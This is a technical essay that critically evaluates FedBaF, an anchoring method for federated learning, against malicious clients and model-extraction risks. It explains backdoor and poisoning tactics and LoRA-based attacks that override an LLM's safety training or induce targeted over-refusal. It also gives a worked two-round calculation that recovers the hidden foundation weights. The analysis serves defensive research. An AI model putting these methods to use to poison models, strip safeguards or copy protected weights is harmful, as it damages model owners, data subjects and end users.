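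The weather results are very weak evidence. Ten clients hold 10 to 20 photographs each, and only a tenth of the clients take part at a time, so each average comes from a single client. Every score on the shared test set is an even number, which suggests about 50 test images. FedBaF's 12-point lead with the first foundation model would then be six photographs, and with the second it trails by one photograph. The gain of up to 15.8 per cent for non-IID data in Park and colleagues' abstract appears to be this 12-point lead, as 88 is 15.8 per cent more than 76. FedBaF also needed about twice as much computation as weight initialisation to reach 60 per cent accuracy on non-IID data in these tests.

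FedBaF lost most of its lead over weight initialisation in the language experiments when Park and colleagues replaced FedAvg with FedAdam. The FedAvg results look like FedBaF's best, with perplexity a quarter lower than weight initialisation on the smaller foundation model, but FedAvg seems to have trained the model badly. With FedAdam, even the random start reached 157.9, better than weight initialisation had managed with FedAvg, while weight initialisation reached 45.9 and FedBaF 43.4. Changing the server's optimiser therefore helped far more than adding FedBaF's anchor. It also reversed the effect of more pre-training, which had made results worse under FedAvg but improved them under FedAdam, to 34.0 for FedBaF and 38.4 for weight initialisation.

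Unlike weight initialisation, FedBaF starts from random weights and keeps pulling the model toward the pre-trained weights $w_{pre}$ during training. Park and colleagues did not test a model that starts at $w_{pre}$ and is then pulled back toward it with the same fading strength. FedBaF's small lead on non-IID data could therefore come from the anchor, or from the noise that a random start mixes into the foundation model's weights.

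## How far an anchor limits malicious clients

An anchor dampens every change to the shared model, including changes from malicious clients. Park and colleagues give this as a second reason to use FedBaF, besides keeping the foundation model private. The damping weakens attacks, but an attacker can easily compensate unless the server also limits the size of updates.

### Dilution

Suppose malicious clients shift the clients' average by $s$. After blending, the shared model is

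$$\frac{(w'_{t+1}+s)+a_t\,w_{pre}}{1+a_t}$$

so the attack moves it by $s/(1+a_t)$ instead of $s$. If one client in ten is malicious and reports weights displaced by 10, the average moves by 1. With an anchor strength of 1, the shared model moves by only 0.5.

The attacker can cancel this by displacing its weights by 20. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker already multiplied its update by 100 to survive averaging, so another factor of two or three adds little difficulty. FedBaF partly randomises $a_t$, but the attacker does not need to know it exactly. Backdoors in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor still worked well when the attacker multiplied by less than the full factor, and multiplying by more did not ruin the model's accuracy.

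Norm clipping prevents the attacker from offsetting the anchor by sending a larger update. If the server caps the length of every update at 2, displacements of 10 and 20 both become 2. In either case the average moves by 0.2, and the anchor halves this to 0.1 in the blended model.

The anchor may also spoil an attack by moving the model somewhere the attacker didn't expect. An attacker designs its backdoor around $w_t$, but with a strength of 1 the server moves the model halfway from the clients' average to $w_{pre}$. FedBaF's clients don't have $w_{pre}$, so they can't easily predict the resulting weights, and a backdoor that works near $w_t$ may not work there. This should matter mostly in the first few rounds, when the blend moves the model furthest.

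### The same discount for honest clients

Malicious clients can also attack in every round. Take the constant pull from the previous section, where honest clients close a fraction $\eta$ of the gap to $w^*$ each round, and let attackers add a shift $s$ to every average. The model then settles at

$$w=\frac{\eta\,w^*+a\,w_{pre}+s}{\eta+a}$$

The attack displaces the model by $s/(\eta+a)$, compared with $s/\eta$ without an anchor. With $\eta=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, an anchor strength of $a=0.5$ halves the displacement from 0.2 to 0.1, but it also leaves the model halfway between $w_{pre}$ and $w^*$. The anchor always reduces the attack's displacement and the model's progress from $w_{pre}$ to $w^*$ by the same fraction, because the server pulls back every change by the same proportion, whoever made it.

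Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the foundation model. In the worst case, the attackers push in the same direction as the anchor, and the two errors add up. Some algebra shows that the anchored model is still closer to $w^*$ than the unanchored one if

$$\lVert w_{pre}-w^*\rVert<\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\eta}$$

The right-hand side is how far the attackers would move the model without an anchor. An anchor is therefore sure to help only when the foundation model is better, in this sense, than the model the attackers would otherwise produce. If the attack is weak, the anchor can easily do more harm than the attackers.

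### When the pull fades

FedBaF starts with a strength between 1 and 2, which reduces a first-round shift to between a half and a third of its size. In the earlier example, the strength falls to between 0.01 and 0.02 by the hundredth round, so a shift of 1 is only reduced to between 0.98 and 0.99. The anchor therefore dilutes late attacks very little, and these tend to last the longest.

These figures understate the anchor's effect on a backdoor already in the model. If honest clients never change the weights that carry the backdoor, FedAvg leaves it in place, but the anchor pulls those weights a little closer to $w_{pre}$ in each round. If the backdoor arrives in the hundredth round and the clients' changes stay at a tenth of their first-round size, FedBaF removes about 70 per cent of those weights' displacement from $w_{pre}$ over the next 100 rounds. If the changes are a hundredth of their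 first-round size, it removes about 12 per cent.

An attacker who takes part again during those rounds can restore the backdoor. The anchor's slow pull also erases knowledge from honest clients that few of them reinforce, such as what the model learned about a rare disease from one hospital.

### Steering the anchor

FedBaF's anchor strength depends on how much the model changed in the round. Park and colleagues point out that a large $\tau_t$ can be a sign of an attack. The pull gets stronger in response, which helps against crude attacks that move the model a long way. But malicious clients can influence how much the model changes, so they also have some control over the anchor's strength.

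Malicious clients could try to stop the pull toward $w_{pre}$ from fading. If they keep the change as large as it was in the first round, the pull's strength in round 200 is still 0.07 to 0.14, enough to hold a slowly improving model about halfway between $w_{pre}$ and $w^*$. This would do fairly little harm because the foundation model is usually decent, and anyone who can move the average that much could probably do more damage in other ways. The attack would make more sense for someone who had also poisoned $w_{pre}$.

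Attackers might gain more from the first round. FedBaF divides the strength in every later round by $\tau_0$, the value it measured at the start. If malicious clients make the first-round change four times as large, they cut every later strength to a quarter of what it would have been. The first-round strength is still between 1 and 2, so the operator wouldn't notice anything unusual from that number alone. Norm clipping limits both tactics, neither of which Park and colleagues tested.

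### Shuffled labels

Park and colleagues tested FedBaF's resistance to attack by randomly shuffling the labels on some clients' data. These clients made up 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the total and otherwise trained normally. In the strongest attack, half the clients were malicious and made five times as many passes over their data as the honest ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg as the underlying method.

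| Model and client data | Malicious clients | Random start | Weight initialisation | FedBaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, non-IID | none | 57.3 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| | 10% | 49.0 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| | 20% | 43.6 | 59.8 | 61.9 |
| | 50% | 39.4 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| | 50%, longer training | 35.4 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Official Vision Transformer, IID | none | 47.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| | 50% | 42.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
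| | 50%, longer training | 37.8 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Official Vision Transformer, non-IID | none | 41.3 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| | 50% | 33.7 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| | 50%, longer training | 28.7 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

With the ResNet, the random start lost 21.9 points under the strongest attack, weight initialisation lost 15.5 and FedBaF lost 12.4. Most of the protection therefore came from using a foundation model at all, and FedBaF added about three points. Much of FedBaF's 25.6-point lead over the random start already existed without an attack.

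The Vision Transformer results are less favourable to pre-training. On non-IID data, weight initialisation lost 30.4 points of accuracy and FedBaF lost 21.1, while the random start lost 12.6. The random start had less accuracy to lose, but weight initialisation also lost the largest share of its accuracy, at 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the random start and 30 per cent for FedBaF. On IID data, weight initialisation beat FedBaF at every level of attack.

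FedBaF's advantage over weight initialisation is largest when malicious clients train for longer. With the Vision Transformer on non-IID data and half the clients malicious, it led by 1.6 points when those clients trained for the normal time and by 10 points when they trained for longer. The lead grew with longer malicious training in all eight non-IID comparisons that Park and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, using different underlying methods and foundation models. One would expect this if FedBaF's pull responds to large updates. But the scores are again the best of three trials, and attacks probably make results vary more between trials, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

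The language experiments don't show the same benefit. With the smaller foundation model and FedAvg, making half the clients malicious raised weight initialisation's perplexity from 172.8 to 330.6 and FedBaF's from 128.6 to 298.4. FedBaF's perplexity was still lower, but it had risen by a larger factor. The random start's perplexity fell from 536.5 to 501.6, which suggests that its training was going too badly for the attack to make much difference. With FedAdam and the larger foundation model, weight initialisation scored 93.0 and FedBaF 95.8 under the same attack.

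A model reached 61 per cent accuracy even though half its clients were malicious. The server picked ten of 100 clients per round, so malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in more than a third of the rounds. A median would offer no guarantee in those rounds, but an anchor does not need an honest majority. The attack was also weak, because updates trained on randomly wrong labels are inconsistent and partly cancel when the server averages many clients. In the non-IID runs, each client had only two classes, in equal numbers, so if the labels were shuffled within each client, about half stayed correct.

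### Why this is not a test of backdoors

Park and colleagues call the clients with shuffled labels backdoor attackers, but the attack has no trigger and no chosen output. It lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary images, which is what the experiments measure. A good backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged, so a model could score well on this test and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever a blue sticker appears. Testing for backdoors would require training malicious clients on triggered images and reporting the attack success rate. For backdoors, Park and colleagues offer only an argument from the blending formula that the foundation model dilutes malicious updates.

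Changing labels is also one of the weaker attacks a malicious client can make. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who manipulated the updates of 1 per cent of clients could install a backdoor as successfully as one who poisoned the data of 20 per cent. A single malicious client in a single round could raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on the main task.

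Attackers who want to ruin the model can also do much more damage when they plan around the defence. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) calculated updates that would push the shared model as far as possible in the opposite direction to honest training. Against Krum, a robust rule that picks the one client model closest to its neighbours, the attack raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75. Attacks that flipped labels had limited success against robust rules. An anchor that withstands flipped labels may therefore do much worse against an attacker who plans around it.

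### Does a pre-trained start help robust aggregation?

Park and colleagues used FedAvg, FedProx and FedAdam, none of which is designed to resist attackers. An operator worried about malicious clients would more likely combine a foundation model with a robust aggregation rule such as the median. This combination looks promising because such rules work best when honest updates are similar, and pre-training makes them more similar.

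Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show what a robust rule can and can't achieve. Suppose $q$ of $m$ clients are malicious, and let $f_H$ be the average loss of the honest ones. Two constants, $G$ and $B$, limit how much the honest clients disagree:

$$\frac{1}{m-q}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla f_H(w)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f_H(w)\rVert^2$$

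$G$ covers disagreement that remains even at the best weights, while $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the size of the average gradient. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of $f_H$ (not FedProx's $\mu$). Then no algorithm can guarantee a final excess loss below

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{m-(2+B^2)\,q}$$

and no guarantee is possible at all once the malicious share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$.

This error floor exists because the server can't tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one. If $B=0$, the second fraction is 1/8 when one client in ten is malicious and 2 when four in ten are, so the floor is sixteen times higher. If $B^2=2$, robust training can fail with a quarter of the clients malicious. Allouah and colleagues saw this when they trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and gave each client a single digit. All four robust rules they tested failed to converge once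 more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

Their upper bound shows where the starting weights come in. Let $c$ measure how badly malicious clients can mislead the rule, relative to the spread of honest updates, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. After $T$ rounds with one step each,

$$f_H(w_T)-f_H(w^*)\;\le\;\frac{c\,G^2}{2\mu(1-cB^2)}+e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-cB^2)T}\left[f_H(w_0)-f_H(w^*)\right]$$

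A better start lowers only the second term, which vanishes with enough rounds anyway, and leaves the first term, the floor, unchanged. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues also give a version of the bound where the floor depends on the honest clients' gradients at $w^*$, which do not depend on where training began. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the analysis to clients that compute gradients from random batches. The noise from this sampling adds a second floor, which clients can remove by averaging their gradients over several steps. The floor from disagreement among honest clients remains, and Ruan and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for the methods they study.

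Taken literally, this theory implies that a foundation model saves time but offers no lasting protection. Even so, shorter training gives a malicious client fewer chances to attack. If ten of 100 clients are chosen each round, a malicious client gets about 20 chances in 200 rounds but only about five in 50.

The theory may also be too pessimistic about neural networks. Training from a foundation model can reach a different solution than training from a random start, and honest clients might disagree less at that solution. Existing measurements of client drift after pre-training are mixed. An experiment that compared random and pre-trained starts under the same robust rule and attack would settle much of this.

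Unlike a starting point, an anchor changes the floor. Suppose each client adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_{pre}\rVert^2$ to its loss. The penalty changes every honest client's gradient by the same amount, so their disagreement stays the same, but it raises the least curvature from $\mu$ to $\mu+\lambda$. With $B=0$, the upper bound's floor falls from $cG^2/2\mu$ to $cG^2/2(\mu+\lambda)$. However, the new floor is for excess loss on the penalised task, whose best weights lie closer to $w_{pre}$ than the original task's. As with blending, the operator accepts a known bias in return for a smaller effect from attackers.

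### Backdoors near convergence

A pre-trained start might also make backdoors last longer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor for 10,000 rounds and inserted the same backdoor at different times. The backdoor quickly disappeared when inserted in the earliest rounds, but tended to last a long time when inserted after about 1,000 rounds, when the model was converging.

They explain this by the size of the honest clients' combined update. Early in training, these clients are all learning common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out, so the combined update is smaller.

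A foundation model has already learned many of the common patterns, so a federated model that starts from one may reach the vulnerable stage within a few rounds. The closer $w_{pre}$ is to $w^*$, the sooner this should happen. This is an extrapolation from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' explanation, since they didn't test pre-trained starts. It could be wrong if fine-tuning changes the relevant weights a lot, for instance when the foundation model is a poor fit for the task.

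How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the attacker's design. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors resembling the honest clients' data faded sooner, probably because honest training overwrote them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, made backdoors more durable by training on many combinations of parts of the trigger. On a traffic-sign dataset, their attack success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50 per cent above the baseline's. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the whole model in one round near convergence as effective but less realistic in real systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually fade.

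Robust rules and clipping help against late backdoors but can reduce accuracy. A median rule lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent even without an attack. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped updates and added noise, an attacker with at least 5 per cent of the clients in a round could still succeed, and settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also made the model much less accurate. Krum made the attack more effective because, as training converges, it tends to choose models close to the current one. An attacker can therefore submit a backdoored model that barely differs from the current one and have the server adopt it whole. Starting from a good model might let clients use a tighter clipping bound, because the model needs to change less, but that needs testing.

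### Malicious clients in language-model fine-tuning

Federated fine-tuning of language models usually freezes the foundation model and trains only a LoRA add-on, but malicious clients are still a threat. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), for example, assumes a frozen model and addresses participants who manipulate the shared LoRA factors.

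Some attackers target the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious clients replace their data with examples of unsafe answers, which they can generate automatically. They then train as instructed, and the server can hardly tell their updates from honest ones. The paper proposes that, after federated training, the server use a language model to generate examples of safe behaviour and fine-tune the shared model on them.

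*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that making 20 per cent of clients malicious, a fairly small share, significantly reduced the safety of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and led to more harmful answers. Larger shares did more damage, and results were much the same for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The foundation model's own weights never changed, so the add-on was enough to override its safety training.

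The two studies reach different conclusions about detection. *Safe-FedLLM* finds that malicious and honest updates form separate patterns in LoRA's $B$ matrices, and uses this to filter out malicious clients before the server combines the updates. The earlier study may have looked at features that don't show this difference. But the patterns are easiest to separate when attackers don't try to avoid detection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attackers evaded fairly sophisticated detectors by adding a training penalty for updates that looked unusual to the server's detector, and a filter for LoRA updates would have to withstand the same tactic.

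Attackers can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals about a chosen topic, such as lawyers, gamers or the Democratic Party. Each honest client has 500 examples of requests and answers, 3 per cent of them for safety training. Without attackers, the shared model gets a high safety score of 95. When 20 per cent of the clients are malicious, both safety and helpfulness tend to fall, partly because safety examples and useful answers make up a smaller share of the training data. This attack might be hard to spot because safety training is also meant to make the model refuse some requests.

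According to the study, fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety training, however well aligned the model was at the start. A federated model's safety therefore depends on the clients' ongoing training as well as its original weights, and operators can't count on it to stay safe even when all the clients are honest.

An operator could add FedBaF's kind of blending to LoRA. If the server mixes the foundation model into $W_0+BA$ with strength $a$, the result is

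$$\frac{(W_0+BA)+a\,W_0}{1+a}=W_0+\frac{BA}{1+a}$$

The anchor shrinks the add-on. This would weaken an attack on the safety training, but it would weaken the useful part of the fine-tuning by the same factor. With an add-on, the clients also already hold $W_0$, so there is nothing left to hide from them.

LoRA's two-part structure gives attackers another opportunity. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) concerns attacks on systems like FedIT, where the server averages the $A$s and $B$s separately. Suppose each factor is a single number, and honest clients send factors of 1 and 3, in either order, so their corrections equal 3. A malicious client that sends 3 and 3 has a correction of 9, although each of its factors looks normal. A server that checks or clips the factors one at a time can miss this, so it would have to check their product, which is what changes the model.

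### Anchors made of trusted data

An operator can also judge updates against data it trusts. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small, clean "root dataset" and trains on it alongside the clients. It then compares the direction of each client's update with that of its own. In tests on six datasets, the resulting model could be as good as one trained by FedAvg without attackers, even when many clients were malicious and adapted their attack to the defence.

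Unlike $w_{pre}$, this kind of anchor moves with training, because the server calculates its reference update from the current model in each round. The server can therefore reject a harmful update late in training without pulling the model back toward old weights, so the anchor does not need to fade. However, the root data must resemble the clients' data closely enough to give the right direction. Fang and colleagues object that the server can hardly know how the clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data may defeat the purpose of federated learning. An operator with a foundation model might use some of its pre-training data, but a direction calculated from everyday photographs could be misleading for skin lesions.

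More recent methods keep the trusted data but use them differently. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server and one honest client, and works even if the number of malicious clients is unknown. For non-IID data, *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) combines training on the server with filtering out suspicious updates and taking the geometric median of the rest, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

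Attackers can exploit trust that builds up over time. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods like *FLTrust* degrade severely when malicious clients behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others. Its own method reduces the clients' updates to the two directions in which they vary most, groups updates that lie close together, and identifies the honest group using a few clients that the server knows to be honest. This first pass may leave out honest clients with unusual data, so a second pass tries to recover them. For a network of hospitals, a few trusted members may be easier to find than a representative public dataset.

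Fang and colleagues' FoundationFL is named after two foundational aggregation rules, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Unlike FedBaF, it doesn't use a foundation model. In each round, the server finds the largest and smallest update to each weight across clients and picks the client whose update is furthest from these extremes. It adds several copies of that update to the pool, then applies the median or trimmed mean. For a single weight, if the three clinics send changes of +4.00, +0.10 and +0.20, the server copies the +0.20.

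The copies make the pool more uniform, so outliers have less influence. Fang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets against 12 attacks and report that it clearly outperformed existing robust methods. But the copies come from the clients, so they add no outside information, and the method assumes that most clients are honest. If most were malicious, the server might copy one of their updates, whereas a foundation model or a trusted dataset would still give the server something those clients hadn't altered.

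## What clients learn when they are sent the foundation model

Curious clients can get the foundation model's weights without sending any dishonest updates, because weight initialisation gives them $w_{pre}$ in the first round. *FISGuard* (2026) describes sending clients these weights as the normal first step when they fine-tune a language model together, and *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) points out that federated learning protects the clients' data but not the model. Robust aggregation can't keep the weights secret, because it acts only on what the clients send back.

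### Four uses for a copy

The simplest thing a client can do with a copied model is use it. *FuSeFL* (2025) notes that the model may have cost its owner a great deal to develop and that some clients may not be trustworthy. According to *SECNEURON* (2025), once other people have the weights, the developer also loses control over what they use them for, such as writing harmful scripts. An owner can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps to prove where a copy came from, which may help in court but doesn't prevent copying.

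Hiding the weights doesn't fully protect the model, because *MirageNet* (2026) notes that model extraction remains possible. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes several such attacks. One recovers part of a language model's last layer from its outputs, and another fine-tunes a copy on a model's responses to random words. These attacks take effort and give only partial or approximate copies.

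A client can also test whether a particular record was in the foundation model's training data, because models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on. Suppose a hospital pre-trained the clinics' model on its own patients, and one clinic has a photograph of a person's skin. The clinic can compare the model's error on that photograph with its errors on similar photographs that the hospital never had. An unusually small error suggests that the person was a patient there. Because the clinic has the weights on its own machine, it can run any number of these tests unnoticed. Park and colleagues add that a malicious client could then send updates that make the shared model worse on the records it has identified.

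A more ambitious attack is to recover training data from the model. Language models can memorise passages and repeat them, and *SECNEURON* warns that these may include trade secrets or personal details. With an image classifier, an attacker can start with noise and adjust the picture until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The result usually resembles a typical member of that class, so it reveals the most when the class is a single person.

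The evidence for these two privacy risks is fairly general. Park and colleagues rely on studies published between 2015 and 2023, and their own experiments measure accuracy and distances between weights rather than leaked records. The risk should vary a lot between models. A network trained for many passes on a few thousand patient records has probably memorised more of each record than one trained for a single pass on a huge collection.

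Finally, the weights make it much easier to design misleading inputs. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can raise the score by 1 by changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.01. In the clinics' case, an attacker could alter an image of a malignant lesion so that it looks unchanged to a doctor but the model labels it benign.

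### When the weights are already public

If $w_{pre}$ is already public, like the official Vision Transformer in some of Park and colleagues' experiments, most of these risks are no longer a reason to keep it from clients. Nobody loses anything if a client copies it. The people in the training data are still exposed, but the server can't protect them by withholding the model, because clients can search it for training records whether or not they join the federation. This doesn't apply when an operator has trained a public model further on private records, because the version it sends out is not public.

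The threat of misleading inputs remains in every case, because clients need $w_t$ to train and so always have full knowledge of the model they are building. FedBaF doesn't change this. Clients can also keep the finished model. Hiding $w_{pre}$ mainly protects the foundation model's other abilities, its training data and other products built on it. Those products could be quite exposed if $w_{pre}$ leaked. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning changes a language model's weights so little that someone with only the pre-trained version can still decode much of what the fine-tuned one is doing.

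### Recovering the anchor from two rounds

FedBaF never sends $w_{pre}$, but every shared model it sends has some of $w_{pre}$ mixed in. Park and colleagues consider the worst case, in which all the clients collude to extract it. The colluders know $w'_{t+1}$, because they can average their own models, and $w_{t+1}$, because the server sends it to them. Rearranging the blending formula gives

$$w_{pre} = w_{t+1} + \frac{w_{t+1} - w'_{t+1}}{a_t}$$

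so the only thing they lack is the anchor strength $a_t = \alpha_t\tau_t$. They can calculate $\tau_t$ themselves. If $\alpha_t$ were constant, Park and colleagues say, colluders could work it out by comparing two rounds. The server therefore draws a new random $\alpha_t$ every round, and Park and colleagues conclude that nobody can extract the weights.

This conclusion is wrong, as a simple geometric argument that is not in the paper shows. The server uses the same $a_t$ for every weight in the model, so after one round the colluders know everything about $w_{pre}$ except one number. They know that $w_{pre}$ lies on the line from $w'_{t+1}$ through $w_{t+1}$, somewhere beyond $w_{t+1}$. After the next round, they have a second line that also passes through $w_{pre}$. Unless the two lines coincide, they meet only at $w_{pre}$.

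For example, suppose a model has three weights and $w_{pre} = (2, -1, 3)$. This example uses hand-picked strengths instead of FedBaF's rule to keep the numbers simple.

| Round | Clients' average (known) | Anchor strength (secret) | Model the server sends (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, −0.5, 1.5) |
| Second | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (1.33, 0.33, 1) |

The direction of each line is the model the server sends minus the clients' average. Every point on the first line is therefore $s \times (1, -0.5, 1.5)$ for some number $s$, and every point on the second is $(1, 1, 0) + r \times (\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, 1)$ for some number $r$. Where the lines meet, all three weights must agree:

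$$s = 1 + \tfrac{r}{3}, \qquad -\tfrac{s}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{2r}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{3s}{2} = r$$

Substituting the third equation into the first gives $s = 2$ and $r = 3$. The second equation then becomes −1 = −1, which confirms the answer. Putting $s = 2$ into the first line gives the foundation model, (2, −1, 3). The colluders can also calculate the secret strengths, $1/(s-1) = 1$ and $1/(r-1) = 0.5$.

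The attack is easier on a real network with millions of weights, because each round adds millions of equations but only one unknown. The method fails if the clients' average moves directly toward or away from $w_{pre}$ between the two rounds, because the lines then coincide. Colluders can easily prevent this by choosing what they send so that the average moves in another direction.

The colluders may not need a second round. FedBaF's first-round strength is between 1 and 2, so in the example $w_{pre}$ lies on the short segment between (1.5, −0.75, 2.25) and (2, −1, 3). They could build a hundred models spaced along this segment and keep the one that works best.

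*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) demonstrates a related attack on real models. The attack uses several fine-tuned versions of one hidden base model, each made by merging a different LoRA correction into the base weights. It starts with the average of the versions as a guess at the base. It then treats the largest low-rank part of each version's difference from that guess as the correction, subtracts it from that version, averages again and repeats. Five versions were enough to recover an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly. For the language model Mistral-7B, the attack used 8 or 12 versions, depending on the type of fine-tuning. FedBaF's colluders have an easier task, since they know the clients' average exactly and lack only one number per round.

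Clients can recover only the weights that the server blends in. If the foundation model is deeper than the shared model, or has a different final layer, the unused layers stay secret. The server could also draw a separate random strength for every weight, which would block the two-line calculation. Clients would still know a range for each weight, such as 1.5 to 2 for the first weight in the first round of the example, and they could gradually narrow it by combining the ranges from different rounds.

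### When only some clients collude

The colluders only need to include every client taking part in a particular round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random and 90 are colluding, all ten will be colluders in about one round in three. If 50 are colluding, this falls to about one round in 1,700.

Small federations are much more exposed. In Park and colleagues' weather experiments, each average comes from a single client, so that client does not need to collude with others. It only has to know that it was the only client in the round and then receive the next shared model.

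When honest clients also take part, the colluders have to guess what those clients sent. If their estimate of the average is off by $e$, their estimate of $w_{pre}$ is off by $e/a_t$, even if they find the right strength. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized participants collude in a first round with strength 1.5. The honest client's model makes up a tenth of the average, so the error in $w_{pre}$ is about 7 per cent of the difference between that model and the colluders' guess at it. A lone curious client would have to guess the other nine models, and its error would be 60 per cent of the difference between their average and its guess at that average.

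$w_{pre}$ is easiest to estimate in the first rounds. In the earlier example, by the hundredth round the strength had fallen to about a hundredth of its first-round value, but the clients' changes had fallen only to a tenth of theirs. If the errors in guessing those changes also shrink to a tenth, the error in the estimate of $w_{pre}$ would be about ten times as large as in the first round.

A lone client's best guess is probably that the others changed the model much as it did. This guess is more accurate when the clients' data are similar, so non-IID data may help to keep the foundation model secret. The client can also combine estimates from many rounds to average out some of the error. FedBaF probably makes copying hard for a single client in a large federation, but only an experiment could show how accurate a copy the client could get.

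### Why distance does not show secrecy

Park and colleagues looked for signs of leakage, but their test could not have detected this attack. For each weight, they divided the gap between the shared model and $w_{pre}$ by the size of the shared model's weight, then averaged the results over all the weights. The lowest value in any of their runs over the first 200 rounds was 1.27, meaning that the gap was on average 127 per cent of the weight's size.

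Park and colleagues next added random noise to the foundation models to see what an error of that size would do. With 127 per cent noise, the ResNet's accuracy fell almost to zero, the Vision Transformer's fell to about 30 per cent, and the language model's perplexity became extremely high. They took this as evidence that clients can't extract the foundation model's knowledge.

The distance test assumes that the attacker will use the shared model, unmodified, as a copy of $w_{pre}$. In the three-weight example, the model sent in the second round scores 2.17 on the same measure, well above 1.27, but the colluders still recover $w_{pre}$ exactly. The measure also depends heavily on weights close to zero. Most of the 2.17 comes from the second weight, where a gap of 1.33 is divided by 0.33.

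Random noise is also a poor substitute for the difference between the two models. That difference comes from training and from blending in known proportions, so an attacker can undo part of it. In Park and colleagues' runs, the shared models were all at least 127 per cent away from $w_{pre}$ on this measure, yet many still worked much better than models trained without $w_{pre}$. A better test would be to have clients try to reconstruct $w_{pre}$, then measure how well the reconstruction works on the foundation model's original task.

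### Sending a weaker stand-in

Other methods withhold part of the foundation model from clients. Xiao and colleagues introduced offsite-tuning, in which the owner divides the network into a few outer layers and a large middle. The client receives the outer layers and an emulator, a compressed substitute for the middle. The client trains the outer layers on its own data with the emulator in place, then returns them to the owner, who fits them around the real middle. For OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model, the client trained the first two and last two layers, and an eight-layer emulator replaced the other 20.

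FedOT is the federated version. In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own method, which removes the less influential half of a language model's layers. The clients train LoRA add-ons throughout the remaining half, and the server combines their updates and puts the trained layers back into the full model. In the table, the scores from Xiao and colleagues are average percentages over eight question-answering tests. Those from Fan and colleagues cover four question-answering and four language-understanding tests, with similar data at each client.

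| Model and method | Full model, no fine-tuning | Full model, ordinary fine-tuning | Full model with the clients' layers | Fine-tuned stand-in at the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, offsite-tuning | 41.9 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, offsite-tuning | 42.5 | 49.9 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| OPT-6.7B, offsite-tuning | 48.5 | – | 53.0 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, FedOT | 50.5 | 77.2 | 53.0 | – |
| LLaMA2-7B, FedProxy | 50.5 | 77.2 | 69.9 | 64.3 |
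| Mistral-7B, FedOT | 66.5 | 80.1 | 67.8 | – |
| Mistral-7B, FedProxy | 66.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 66.4 |

Xiao and colleagues' method did only 0.9 to 1.6 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the two smaller models. In Fan and colleagues' tests, FedOT achieved only about 10 per cent of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and FedProxy achieved about 70 per cent.

Several differences could explain the gap between the studies. Xiao and colleagues trained the emulators for their smaller models to imitate the layers they replaced, which improved the results. Fan and colleagues included tasks where fine-tuning helps far more, so there was more improvement to lose. They were also testing FedOT as a rival to their own method, though letting its clients train the emulator too barely raised its score on LLaMA2-7B. An operator should probably not count on a loss as small as one point.

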